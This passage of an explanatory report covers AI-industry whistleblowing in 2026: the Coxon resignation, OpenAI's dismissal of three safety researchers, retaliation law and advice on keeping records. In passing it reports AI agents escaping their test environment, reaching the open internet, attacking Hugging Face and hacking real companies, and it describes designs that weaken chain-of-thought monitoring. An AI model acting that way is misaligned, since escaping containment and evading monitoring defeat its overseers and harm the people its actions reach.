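3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
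4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth commitment is the most demanding, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, should try it first. A company could therefore make public disclosures less likely by building such a channel.

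OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met the letter's first commitment, apart from the gaps in their promises on mutual agreements and share sales. Both companies had begun to drop their old terms before the letter appeared, so it did not contribute much to the change, and Vox's reporting probably contributed more.

The second commitment is only partly met. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports, as SB 53 now requires of large frontier developers. But neither company's published channel leads to a regulator or an independent organisation, and employees cannot easily verify that either channel is anonymous.

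OpenAI and Anthropic have tolerated a good deal of public criticism from current employees, which is useful for the third commitment but does not bind them to tolerate it in future. No frontier developer appears to have made the fourth commitment. The nearest equivalents are EU and UK laws, both of which predate the letter, that can protect an employee who goes public after an authority has failed to act.

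### Leaving and saying why

The best-known early case began in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wanted to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she says it fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the dispute made the paper far more famous.

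Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee later that month. Several senior safety staff were leaving at the time, so it is hard to tell how much Leike's statement contributed to that decision. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million.

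### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He urged researchers at both companies to "call for different conditions".

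Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg attributes much of this to timing, since Americans had turned against the data centres AI companies were building. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, which suggests an embargo. Such planning is ordinary publicity and has no bearing on whether Coxon was right.

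The main difference between this resignation and earlier ones was that senior colleagues publicly agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that he stayed because he hoped his research would make such an outcome less likely.

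The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, and his reaction was reasonable. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and did not work on alignment. Hubinger ran the relevant research, still worked there and seemed to have little to gain by admitting that it was not on track. But his 10% figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check.

### Amodei's essay

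Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown of AI development, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He argued that even an extra year or two, if companies used it to improve alignment, "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

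The evidence that Coxon changed Amodei's mind is weak. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises the two reasons Amodei gave. AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. Both developments came before the resignation. By 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for voluntary slowdowns (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Coxon more likely affected when Amodei published and how many people paid attention.

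They also disagreed about the remedy. As paddo points out, Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei could therefore endorse most of the warning without accepting that a ban might be needed.

### The response from lawmakers

Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff had received. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and said that he, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate's majority leader, were preparing a bill together. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI.

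Some of this work was already under way. Thune told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while". The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, saw no sign that its Republican leaders considered the matter urgent. Not all Democrats were persuaded either, and one senior member, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

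New York City was quicker to hold a hearing. On 5 October all 51 members of the City Council met to question AI insiders and companies and to consider ten bills. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the council that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully. Kokotajlo said OpenAI had taken days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet.

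Turner gave the most specific account of a company decision. He said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He had already told this story in an essay in July, before the subpoena brought it to a new audience.

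The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the hearing after the office of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that they could face subpoenas. SpaceX's AI division, which includes xAI, received a subpoena but did not attend. When Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. In *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Izaguirre (2026) reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". One of the bills, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation.

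### Why "whistleblower" fits Coxon poorly

Menin described the former employees as whistleblowers (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*), as did much of the press. But in the interview reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future. He identified no broken rule or concealed test result, and AI companies had already publicly acknowledged that their technology might be catastrophic, so his resignation was mainly public criticism.

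He did pass on some inside information. He wrote that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private, and he later testified about unchecked code, a practice outsiders could not see. If he had included dates, examples or documents, that testimony could have been whistleblowing in the ordinary sense. Turner's account of the Pentagon contract comes closer to whistleblowing.

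The label could mislead employees who want to follow Coxon's example. They might assume that whistleblower law covers a similar warning posted while they are still employed, but SB 53 protects disclosures to particular recipients, and a post on X does not go to any of them. The label can also be unfair to the critic, because it leads readers to expect proof of misconduct when the critic is offering a judgement.

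### Staff campaigns in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan puts the number of signatories above 1,300. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories. Two years earlier, nobody then working at OpenAI had signed the Right to Warn letter by name.

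The new letter was easier to sign because it asked the government to act and did not accuse any employer of silencing its staff. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

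Staff have had clearer success with company politics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including bills on transparency in Illinois and auditing in California. OpenAI attributes its positions to the rapid progress of its technology. Both explanations could be true, and companies also had a commercial reason to help shape rules they expected anyway.

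These researchers have unusual bargaining power because very few people can do their work. Curi reports that the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In Hirschman's terms, their voice is effective partly because their exit would be so expensive. A contractor or junior tester who criticised the same donation would be much easier to replace.

### What each company tolerates

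Leading AI companies have what Curi calls "largely freewheeling policies" on posting to X, where their researchers praise their own models, insult rivals and argue about the AI race. The companies differ in what else they have tolerated.

OpenAI accepts a lot of disagreement about policy. A spokesperson told Axios that there was "a lot of debate" inside the company and "that's a good thing". Pachocki has called for a slowdown while serving as chief scientist, and after Coxon resigned, two safety staff posted that they agreed AI companies should slow down. OpenAI is stricter about how staff handle information. In the autumn it dismissed three researchers, who say it punished them for being outspoken. Whether or not they are right, their colleagues may now find it harder to tell which kind of criticism is safe.

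**Anthropic** has tolerated the most striking public criticism. Hubinger said that the company had no plan for its central safety problem. Within a week, the chief executive broadly agreed with the resignation that had prompted the remark. The company's official statement was much blander, referring to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". However, Hubinger and Marks were sympathetic critics who both explained why Anthropic's safety work was worthwhile. It is less clear how the company would treat an employee who accused a named executive of misconduct or urged customers to leave.

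The evidence from **Google DeepMind** is mixed. Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name while working there. Turner published his criticism of the Pentagon deal only after he had left. Gebru's dispute involved a different part of Google and concerned a paper that would have carried the company's name. Employers usually want more control over official research than over a personal post. That interest in control does not justify suppressing a paper because its conclusions are inconvenient, as Gebru's supporters believe Google did. Google said the paper did not meet its standards.

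**xAI** appears to be the least tolerant, though there is little evidence. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an xAI engineer, posted a personal ranking of AI models that placed the forthcoming Grok 3 below several of OpenAI's. By his account, xAI said the post revealed confidential information and told him to delete it or lose his job, and he resigned. Elon Musk had already discussed Grok 3 in public, though.

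### Alarmism and self-interest

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks warnings of extinction are exaggerated and harmful. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But he argues that knowing how to train models does not make someone an expert on how a machine could wipe out humanity, and that Coxon had not explained how it would happen. Marcus also condemned the personal attacks on Coxon, including an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative.

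The size of Coxon's audience does not answer this objection. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", a process described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so 100 million views do not make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

A better reply is that concern about extinction extends beyond a few company insiders. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. These forecasts could be wrong, but they make it harder to dismiss Hubinger as an eccentric. Marks also relied partly on recent incidents that outsiders can check, in which models from several developers hacked into real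 companies. A warning that starts from such incidents deserves more weight than a bare prediction about 2030.

The other charge is that these warnings are advertising, because they imply that the companies' products are very powerful. Marcus believes that a decade of such talk has brought the companies billions in investment. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) describes other critics who think the companies want regulation that would favour the largest firms. Axios replied that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened in private over several months, though it conceded that their vague warnings were "impossible to validate".

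The charge is weak as an explanation of Coxon's own motives. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which Fortune (2026) counted in his favour, and a ban on improving models would hurt OpenAI, where he still held equity. The charge is stronger as an objection to what the companies do with such warnings. Anthropic's stock market listing still went ahead that November, so talk of extinction evidently did not frighten all investors away. A chief executive who agrees that the danger is grave, but concludes that his own company should keep building carefully, is accepting a version of the warning that does not threaten his business.

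## Dismissal after speaking up, and how retaliation is proved

A company that dismisses a critic almost always gives some other reason, such as poor work or careless handling of secrets. That reason may be genuine, because people who raise concerns sometimes break rules too. A court must decide whether the disclosure played any part in the decision and, if so, whether the company would have dismissed the person anyway.

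### The order of proof

Under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, SB 53 and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a retaliation case follows roughly the same order:

1. The employee made a protected disclosure.
2. The employer knew or suspected that the employee had made it.
3. The employer harmed the employee, for example by dismissing them.
4. The disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the decision to do so.
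5. If the employee proves all of this, the employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

The employee only has to show that each of the first four points is more likely true than not. The employer has to prove the fifth by "clear and convincing evidence", which California courts tell juries means highly probable.

Suppose the engineer who built the biological weapons test emails a vice-president, saying that stopping it after nine days breaks the company's published safety framework. Three weeks later the company dismisses the engineer for having sent a test plan to a personal email account. The email is a protected disclosure, because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own framework. It could be harder to prove that whoever made the decision knew about the email. The claim would probably fail if a security manager who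 had never heard of the email decided alone, but it could succeed if the vice-president had asked that manager to look for grounds to dismiss the engineer.

The short gap between the email and the dismissal is evidence that the email contributed to the dismissal. Under section 98.6 of California's Labor Code, a court also presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the protected conduct, though the employer can rebut this.

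The company would then point out that the engineer did send the test plan home. Suppose its records show that 39 other people did the same thing in the past year, and that it dismissed one of them and warned the rest. It would struggle to show that it was highly probable it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. If it had dismissed 35 of the 39, it would probably win, even if the email had made the vice-president furious.

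The California Supreme Court settled this order of proof for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a PPG paint salesman, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later dismissed him, citing missed targets, and a federal judge rejected his claim under an older test that required him to prove the stated reason was a pretext. The California court held that this test did not apply, so an employee can win even if the stated reason is true, provided the report also contributed to the dismissal and the employer cannot prove it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

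In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley has to show that reporting misconduct contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer bore any ill will. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him and said it was cutting staff. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not required proof that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement.

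After Murray's win, the appeals court ordered a new trial in 2025 because the judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision, which the court thought too loose. The contributing-factor test makes retaliation easier for employees to prove, but Murray still had no final judgment more than a decade after UBS dismissed him.

Other laws can make retaliation harder to prove. Many courts require someone who sues under the False Claims Act to prove that they would have kept the job if they had not reported. It usually helps an employee with a choice of claims to include one that uses the contributing-factor test.

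The usual remedies are reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and, under some laws, compensation for distress. If the two sides can no longer work together, a judge may award future pay instead of reinstatement. Courts deduct what the employee earned elsewhere, which makes lost pay a weak remedy for a sought-after AI researcher. Someone on $600,000 a year who finds an equally well-paid job after two months has lost $100,000 in pay. If the dismissal also cost that person $1 million in shares that were about to vest, the shares account for most of the claim.

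### How OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

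The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told the press that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations. On 9 October, after the researchers had responded publicly, OpenAI said it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

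OpenAI did not publicly identify the information or the rules it was referring to. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's vagueness makes its account hard to check, but it is not good evidence that the company had no case. Employers often say little about why they dismissed someone, partly because a false accusation could be defamatory.

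The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a four-page letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies that deal with safety and the company's mission. They also posted separate explanations on X, each giving a different reason for the dismissal.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer | Evidence that could settle it |
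|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation | His instructions, and the rules in force at the time |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was arranging commitments between companies with senior support, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details | The documents he shared, and his managers' replies |
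| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes | Access logs, and her requests to the IT department |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally, in a meeting with its head of safety, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. If he is right, there may be no written record of what the company told him.

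In the letter, the three also deny being the source for an article in The Information. At the start of September, it had reported on a technique that could make OpenAI's new Astra model harder to monitor. Researchers often monitor a model by reading its "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers, and the technique could make this less useful. The three say they did not know who the source was. They had a plausible reason not to leak, because they were trying to get rival companies to agree on limits to such designs, and they say the article undermined that work. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

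Most of the letter is about the people still at OpenAI. The researchers asked the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside it, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The last request is the most useful to employees, because if Korbak's conduct was normal in August and a reason for dismissal in September, his former colleagues can't know what might get them dismissed. If OpenAI had a clear rule all along, publishing it would be the easiest way to show that.

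### The phones and the Signal chats

A more specific account of the investigation emerged later in October. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that disappearing messages were turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

Signal can automatically delete messages after a set time. Plenty of people use this setting simply for privacy, especially if they work in security, though an investigator may suspect that they are hiding something. The investigator can tell from the setting that messages are missing, but not what they contained. Using it would matter more if OpenAI required staff to keep messages about work. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

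Talking to Redwood was not necessarily suspicious either. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that OpenAI had itself given METR and Redwood six days of access after the Hugging Face breach. That access did not allow every employee to tell Redwood everything, but because of it OpenAI would need to show what was wrong with these particular conversations.

California generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' private messages. It makes an exception when the employer reasonably believes that the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and OpenAI could try to rely on this exception to ask to see an employee's personal phone. The exception would not justify searching the phone for other things, such as the employee's contact with a journalist about an unrelated subject.

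### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Among their 11 sets of questions, they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies.

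These are the right questions, but Casar had made up his mind early. When the news broke, before anyone outside OpenAI knew what the researchers had shared, he posted that it looked as if the company was "firing whistleblowers". The 29 October letter is therefore good evidence of political pressure on OpenAI, but it doesn't help establish why the company dismissed the researchers.

The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November. No reply from OpenAI appears to have become public by early December, though the company may have replied privately. It did not have to answer, because a letter from individual members is not a subpoena. Earlier correspondence gives little reason to think a reply would satisfy the lawmakers. After dozens of members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August about security lapses, both companies sent some information, but Rep. Greg Casar complained in *Casar Responds to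 OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been open enough.

### Could the researchers prove retaliation?

Even if everything Korbak says is true, including that OpenAI dismissed him because of how he talked to METR, he would not have proved retaliation in the legal sense. METR is a private organisation, and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects disclosures to private organisations. OpenAI could accept his account in court and still argue that the dismissal was lawful.

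Each researcher would instead have to identify a protected disclosure, most likely one made inside OpenAI. The letter describes a culture in which they could raise safety concerns openly, but it does not describe a specific report that the company was breaking the law or creating a catastrophic danger, though one may exist. Korbak had investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Section 1102.5 could protect him if he warned a superior that this broke a promise in OpenAI's published safety framework, but probably not if he only said that the trend worried him. SB 53 might still apply, but only if he had good grounds to think that the danger was catastrophic.

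Balesni would also have trouble showing that he made a protected disclosure. He says he discussed monitoring with directors and top executives, who can receive one. But negotiating an agreement between companies is ordinary work, and a court would want to know when he told them that something was unlawful or catastrophically dangerous. Wang did go to an executive within minutes, but she was reporting her own mistake.

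If a dismissed employee did make a protected disclosure to a superior, knowledge of the disclosure and harm to the employee would be fairly easy to prove, because the superior received the warning and dismissal is plainly a harm.

The evidence that speaking up caused the dismissals is mixed. The dismissals were abrupt and came while OpenAI was facing investigations and repeated disclosures about its AI agents. The company also publicly described three apparently different incidents in the same general terms. On the other hand, 394 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 petition on pacing AI development, and OpenAI did not dismiss them all. Its chief scientist called for a slowdown and kept his job. Being outspoken about safety does not seem to have been enough to get someone dismissed, which makes OpenAI's explanation somewhat more plausible. It does not rule out a narrower motive, such as anger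 about what outsiders had learned.

OpenAI would then have to defend each dismissal separately. Wang's may be the hardest to defend if the logs match her account, because companies normally want staff to report an accidental breach quickly. But a harsh dismissal can still be lawful, and without a protected disclosure, OpenAI would not have to prove that its decision was fair.

None of the three appears to have filed a public lawsuit by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about the strength of their cases, because employees generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5 and an arbitration clause could keep a claim private. On the public evidence, OpenAI may have treated them unfairly and they may also have broken its rules, but possibly neither fact would decide a retaliation case.

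### Whether the law should protect disclosures to safety groups

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who argues in his work with Arnold for stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, said soon after the dismissals that he did not yet have a firm opinion on them. He said he knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside safety organisation. He added that such disclosure "probably shouldn't be" protected, but stressed that this did not make OpenAI's decision right.

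There is a good case for his view. A government agency has legal duties and answers to elected politicians, whereas anyone can start a group and call it a safety organisation. Some of these groups take money from people with a stake in a rival company, and researchers move freely between them and the companies they study. If the law protected disclosures to all of them, an employee could give details of an unreleased model to a friend at a three-person nonprofit, and the company would have little control over what happened next. The researchers also had an official alternative in the week of the dismissals, since California's Attorney General had just subpoenaed OpenAI about its security incidents.

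The opposing argument starts from what outsiders would not know without such disclosures. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner and the whistleblower advocate Amber Scorah, points out that Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September. About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", committing AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch, Turner and Scorah say OpenAI dismissed people two days later for allegedly sharing information with evaluators.

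They also argue that OpenAI has not earned the right to decide what evaluators learn. It disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face did, then kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Employees may therefore wait a long time for the company to share such information.

This argument is convincing on why evaluators need information the company would prefer to withhold, but less so on why each employee should decide which evaluator gets what. A company can sensibly promise METR access to test logs while forbidding staff to describe a model's design to METR in private chats. Koch, Turner and Scorah treat OpenAI's promise and the dismissals as contradictory. The two conflict only if the researchers shared the kind of information OpenAI had promised to share, and nobody outside the dispute knows whether they did.

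A law could protect more than Bullock would by covering reports to a short list of government-approved evaluators, if they keep technical secrets and have no financial tie to a competitor. The employee would still have to reasonably believe that there was a serious danger or a violation. The company would know in advance who might receive its secrets. The main difficulty is that evaluators depend on AI companies for access and often for work, so they might be reluctant to act on a report that embarrassed one of those companies.

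### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have since opened their own authorised route. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

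OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but not Redwood. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The three researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI also does not seem to have turned against the organisations Balesni was close to, since it included Apollo, of which he was a founding member.

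Comparing embedded evaluators to bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. An examiner works for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave. An embedded evaluator is there because the company agreed to it. Embedded evaluators should still catch some problems that a brief visit would miss. METR and Redwood had six days after the Hugging Face breach, while someone who works in the building for months can notice that a test that should take four weeks has finished early.

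An engineer who shows an embedded evaluator the shortened test, within the scope the company has agreed, does not breach a confidentiality agreement, because the company has authorised the conversation. But the conversation is still unlikely to count as a protected disclosure. If the company dismissed the engineer for it, the engineer could be in much the same legal position as Korbak.

The engineer can fix this by also sending the concern to a superior in writing, preferably before the conversation, and by naming the rule the company has broken. The engineer should also check the evaluator's scope. If nobody will say whether that scope includes unreleased models, emailing a manager to confirm what staff may discuss is much better than guessing. A refusal would at least be clear, and the engineer could then take the evidence to the Attorney General.

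### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

OpenAI had already faced an accusation of retaliation that year. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive, named in Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026) as Ryan Beiermeister. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she had raised concerns about child safety; the dismissal followed within weeks. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. KFGO reports that she called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false".

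Beiermeister raised her concerns inside the company, so unlike the three researchers, she spoke to a recipient the law covers. Whether section 1102.5 protects her depends on what she said. Opposing a product because it is unwise is not a protected disclosure, but warning that it would break a child protection law could be, even if she turned out to be wrong. Her emails would probably show whether she gave such a warning, but the public accounts do not quote them. SB 53 would not help her, because erotica does not fit its definition of a catastrophic risk.

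If she did report a likely violation, the next steps would favour her, because OpenAI knew of her objections, dismissal is a harm, and a gap of a few weeks would fall within California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. The case would then depend on OpenAI's defence.

A complaint of sex discrimination is a serious reason for dismissal, and an employer could not invent one without leaving evidence. Somebody presumably made the complaint, and OpenAI had a legal duty to take it seriously. A court would ask whether it came before or after the executive objected to the feature, who investigated it, and whether the investigator spoke to witnesses she suggested. The court would also compare her treatment with that of other executives who had faced similar complaints. If an independent investigator had found serious discrimination and OpenAI normally dismissed people for it, the company should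 win. Its position would be much weaker if executives who wanted the launch had run the investigation.

In a retaliation claim, she would have to prove that her objections contributed to her dismissal, but not that they were the main reason or that the discrimination complaint was false. OpenAI would then carry the heavier burden. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove her dismissal was retaliation, which is true of anyone outside OpenAI but makes the legal task sound harder than it is. Outsiders cannot judge from two short denials which side would succeed.

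### Records to keep

The side with better records has a large advantage in retaliation cases. The company usually has most of the records, so employees should start keeping their own well before any dispute.

An employee's private notes of conversations about the concern can also identify important documents, for example "my email to the head of testing, 3 March, about the framework". The employee does not need a copy, because a lawyer can later use the description to demand the email from the company. If the email were missing, the company would have to explain why.

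Whether an employee had permission to talk to outsiders matters as much as the concern they raised. Korbak and Balesni both say they were doing their jobs when they did so, and Balesni says he checked with his managers. A written reply from a manager saying "yes, you can send METR this version" would be much stronger evidence than a memory of the conversation. Someone in that position should ask for a new one whenever the arrangement changes, even if it feels fussy.

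Employees can normally keep their own contracts, equity documents, pay records and performance reviews. In California, current and former employees can also request a copy of their personnel file, which the employer must normally provide within 30 days. A run of good reviews is useful if the company later says it dismissed the employee for poor work. A case may also depend on which version of a company policy was in force, so it helps to read the policies regularly and save dated copies of any that are public.

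Copying confidential files can weaken even a good claim. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an employee who feared dismissal because of her age had copied confidential financial documents to protect herself. The US Supreme Court ruled that the copying did not defeat her claim. But an employer that discovers such copying, and proves that it would have dismissed the employee for it, can usually avoid reinstating them and limit back pay to the period before the discovery. It is safer for an employee who thinks a document may vanish to ask a lawyer before copying it.

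Secretly recording the meeting can also be illegal. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, so someone in Korbak's position could not lawfully have done it. A good alternative is to send an email from a personal account that evening, stating what the manager said, asking the company to correct any errors, and requesting the reason for the dismissal in writing. Even if the company doesn't answer, the employee will have a dated account written before anyone had hired a lawyer.

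Anyone who expects a dispute should turn off disappearing messages. A judge who finds that an employee deliberately destroyed evidence can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable to the employee. The deleted messages may also have proved that the employee had shared nothing secret.

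## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023

In autumn 2023, two senior executives at OpenAI took their concerns about the chief executive, Sam Altman, to the board, which alone could dismiss him. The directors believed them and announced on 17 November that Altman was leaving. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were off the board.

Much of the evidence about the removal became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the mission of the charity he had helped to found. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict. The jury did not rule on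 the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his board. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

The witnesses testified under oath, but nearly all of them had something at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, valued his shares in the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had founded a competing company. The former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were defending their own decision.

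### Who sat on the board

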